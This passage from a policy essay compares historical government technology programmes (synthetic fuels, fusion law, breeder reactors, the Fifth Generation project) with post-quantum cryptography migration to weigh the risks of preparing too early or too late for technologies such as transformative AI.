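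The case for this policy depended on the price of oil. President Reagan recalled in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation* (1984) that forecasters in 1980 expected oil to reach $75 to $125 a barrel by 1990. The average price in 1990 was less than $25.

The production targets were unrealistic even without the fall in prices. *The death of synfuels*, by the energy economist Hans Landsberg in *Resources*, points out that one plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. To meet the 1987 target, companies would have had to find sites for ten such plants and make untested technology work within seven years. Nobody completed a plant of that size. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement, although that was 6 to 12 per cent of the target.

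When oil prices weakened in 1982, companies cancelled their projects. Congress cut the Corporation's funds by nearly half in 1984 and closed it in April 1986. Under the original law, the Corporation was to end "in no event prior to September 1992".

Landsberg thought the basic mistake was to set a target for how much fuel to produce by a certain date, when the country mainly needed to learn how to make it. The target led officials to favour the largest plants they could approve. A programme built around learning could have paid for a few smaller plants of different kinds and still been useful when prices fell.

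Some of the plants survived, including the Cool Water project in California, which turned coal into gas and burned it to generate electricity. The Energy Department had backed the Great Plains plant in North Dakota with a $1.5 billion loan guarantee, and the government took the plant over when its sponsors defaulted. A local electricity cooperative bought it in 1988 and has continued to make gas there. But Landsberg also reported that the Corporation's failure had damaged the reputation of synthetic fuel, and that the government was close to ruling out any support for it.

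During the same years, the United States was filling its emergency oil reserve. By Reagan's figures, the reserve could have replaced all imports for less than 17 days in 1980 and more than 80 days by 1984. Stored oil protects a country from a sudden shortage whether long-term prices rise or fall, so this policy did not depend on the 1990 forecast.

### The fusion law of 1980

The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which President Carter signed in October of that year, called for a large engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration power plant at the turn of the century. In the Act's findings, Congress blamed the pace of progress on a lack of money, not on technical barriers.

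Physics Today reported at the time that the Energy Department had called an earlier version of the bill unrealistically ambitious. That version would have required a test facility by 1987. The final version allowed three more years but still assumed that engineers could design a power plant before anyone had produced a fusion reaction that largely sustained itself.

Congress also found that the programme would need to double its funding within seven years, but authorised only whatever sums later laws might provide. Fusion spending instead fell in the second half of the 1980s. The department never built the engineering device, and no demonstration plant had been built by the end of 2000. According to Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), federal law still included the goal of a plant at the turn of the twenty-first century.

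It is therefore hard to say whether the date was wrong because the physics was too difficult or because the money never came. Supporters of fusion can blame Congress for the lack of funding, and without that funding Congress could not test its own finding about money. The cuts also wasted equipment that had already been built. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished a $372 million machine for an alternative fusion method in 1986, and the government shut it down before it ran any experiments.

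### Post-quantum cryptography

Websites, banks and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely and check each other's identity. A large enough quantum computer could break the usual methods within hours. No such computer is known to exist, and predictions of its arrival range from 2029 to well into the 2030s.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements for cryptography that quantum computers could break in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires the most important federal systems to use the new methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The target for other federal systems is 2035. A 2024 White House estimate put the cost to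 federal agencies at $7.1 billion over a decade, excluding national security systems.

Preparing this early makes sense because spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once they have a quantum computer that can decrypt it. Past changes of encryption have also taken 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, cybersecurity adviser Ari Schwartz warns that "we lose" if security is paid for after an incident, as it usually is.

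The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the argument to an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until the quantum computer arrives. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

some data will be exposed even if the replacement starts today.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives at the end of 2044. If the hospital starts at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2036, and spies can read only seven years of records that should still be secret. If it waits until the end of 2034, they can read 15 years of such records.

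Defenders of early migration often say that the exact date doesn't matter, and the inequality supports this for long-lived secrets over a wide range of dates, but not for everything. If the quantum computer came in 2060, the hospital could safely wait until 2035. A shop whose card payments need protection for a year could wait even longer. NIST's advice to move the most sensitive systems first therefore fits the inequality better than rushing to move every system would.

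A standard written early could also turn out to be weak. NIST reduced this risk by inviting cryptographers around the world to publicly attack the candidates for years. In 2022 researchers took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering as an additional standard. They broke it before anyone depended on it.

The main standards still use similar mathematics. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the type of problem behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in practice, the attack would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the panel advised organisations to continue migrating, but to build systems that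 let them replace an algorithm quickly. NIST also has a signature standard that uses different mathematics, and it has chosen a backup for ML-KEM.

Two days later the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up, citing discoveries by AI companies. The White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, saw no immediate or widespread threat, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026). The same article reports that 73 per cent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses the new encryption. Older equipment is much further behind, and in October the Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately.

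Nobody can yet say whether early preparation for quantum computers was worth the money. If a useful one never arrives, the preparation will have had only smaller benefits, such as better records of where organisations use encryption and the ability to change it when someone finds a flaw unrelated to quantum computing.

### Comparing the commitments

| Programme | Ease of stopping | Technical approach | What lasted |
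|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Easy, with a ten-year term | Logic programming | Trained engineers and, in the US, a research law |
| Breeder reactors | Slow and expensive | Almost all used sodium coolant | Test data, sites and plutonium |
| Synthetic fuels | Easy, except for loan guarantees | Several fuels and methods | A few plants |
| Fusion law | Little to stop | One leading design plus alternatives | Research groups that predated the law |
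| Post-quantum cryptography | Possible if systems are flexible | Mostly related mathematics, with backups | New standards, already in wide use |

How a government paid for a technology strongly affected how easily it could stop. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation offered companies a guaranteed price for their fuel, which cost nothing until a plant produced some. The Great Plains loan guarantee left taxpayers responsible for a plant after its sponsors withdrew. A price guarantee works better when a technology's arrival date is uncertain, because the company bears much of the cost of a delay. But few companies will accept such terms for a technology that might take 18 years.

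Breeder programmes were hard to stop because others had come to depend on them. In his chapter of Cochran and colleagues' report, Tatsujiro Suzuki lists a law that gave Japan's nuclear agency the job of developing breeders and annual payments to towns that accepted nuclear facilities. Japan also needed somewhere to send spent fuel, and a future breeder justified the plant that would reprocess it. These reasons to continue remained after the original forecast had failed. A large AI project could gain similar supporters if it spread its data centers and jobs across enough districts.

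Committing to one approach did the most damage when nobody could test it cheaply beforehand. MITI chose logic programming before it knew whether the applications would work, and ICOT's hardware made it expensive to switch to another approach. NIST examined rival methods on paper first, so it could rule out weak ones before choosing. Congress also required research on alternative fusion designs, but did not protect that research in its later budgets.

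Failure hurt the reputation of synthetic fuels within a few years, and most Western countries abandoned breeder reactors. AI funding was also low in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Fifth Generation project was one cause, and another was that companies had oversold expert systems, programs that tried to capture a specialist's knowledge in rules. Funding returned once new methods worked, though by then many researchers had spent years avoiding the term "AI".

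### Forecasts that were too late

Choosing programmes that missed their dates makes caution look wiser than it is. Governments have also expected technologies too late:

- **The Soviet atomic bomb.** In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test. It took place that August.
- **Long-range missiles.** The US Air Force cancelled its intercontinental missile project in 1947, when many experts thought an accurate weapon was far away. It started again in 1951, but in 1957 the Soviet Union became the first country to fly such a missile successfully.
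- **Shale gas.** In the early 2000s American officials expected gas production to fall short and encouraged terminals for importing it. Better drilling soon made the country a major producer, and the owners of the Sabine Pass terminal, opened in 2008, had to rebuild it to export gas.
- **Quantum computers.** Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* describes how the expected date for breaking today's encryption has moved from 2035 to as early as 2030. This forecast could still move back.

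The 1949 intelligence error about the Soviet atomic bomb is the most uncomfortable comparison for anyone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s. Analysts expected the first Soviet test in four years, but it took place less than two months later. An official who had planned for the later date would have had no time to correct the mistake.

These cases cannot show how often governments act too early or too late, because they are not a random sample. Failed programmes are easier to find than cases where a government never prepared, because they leave budgets and evaluation reports behind. Breeders and synthetic fuels are imperfect comparisons for late AI. Engineers could make both, but the expected shortages of uranium and oil did not last, so buyers had no reason to pay extra. Fusion and the Fifth Generation project are closer comparisons, because the technology itself fell short. Apart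 from the plutonium, acting too early mostly wasted money and effort, whereas acting too late on transformative AI could do far more harm than any of these programmes risked.
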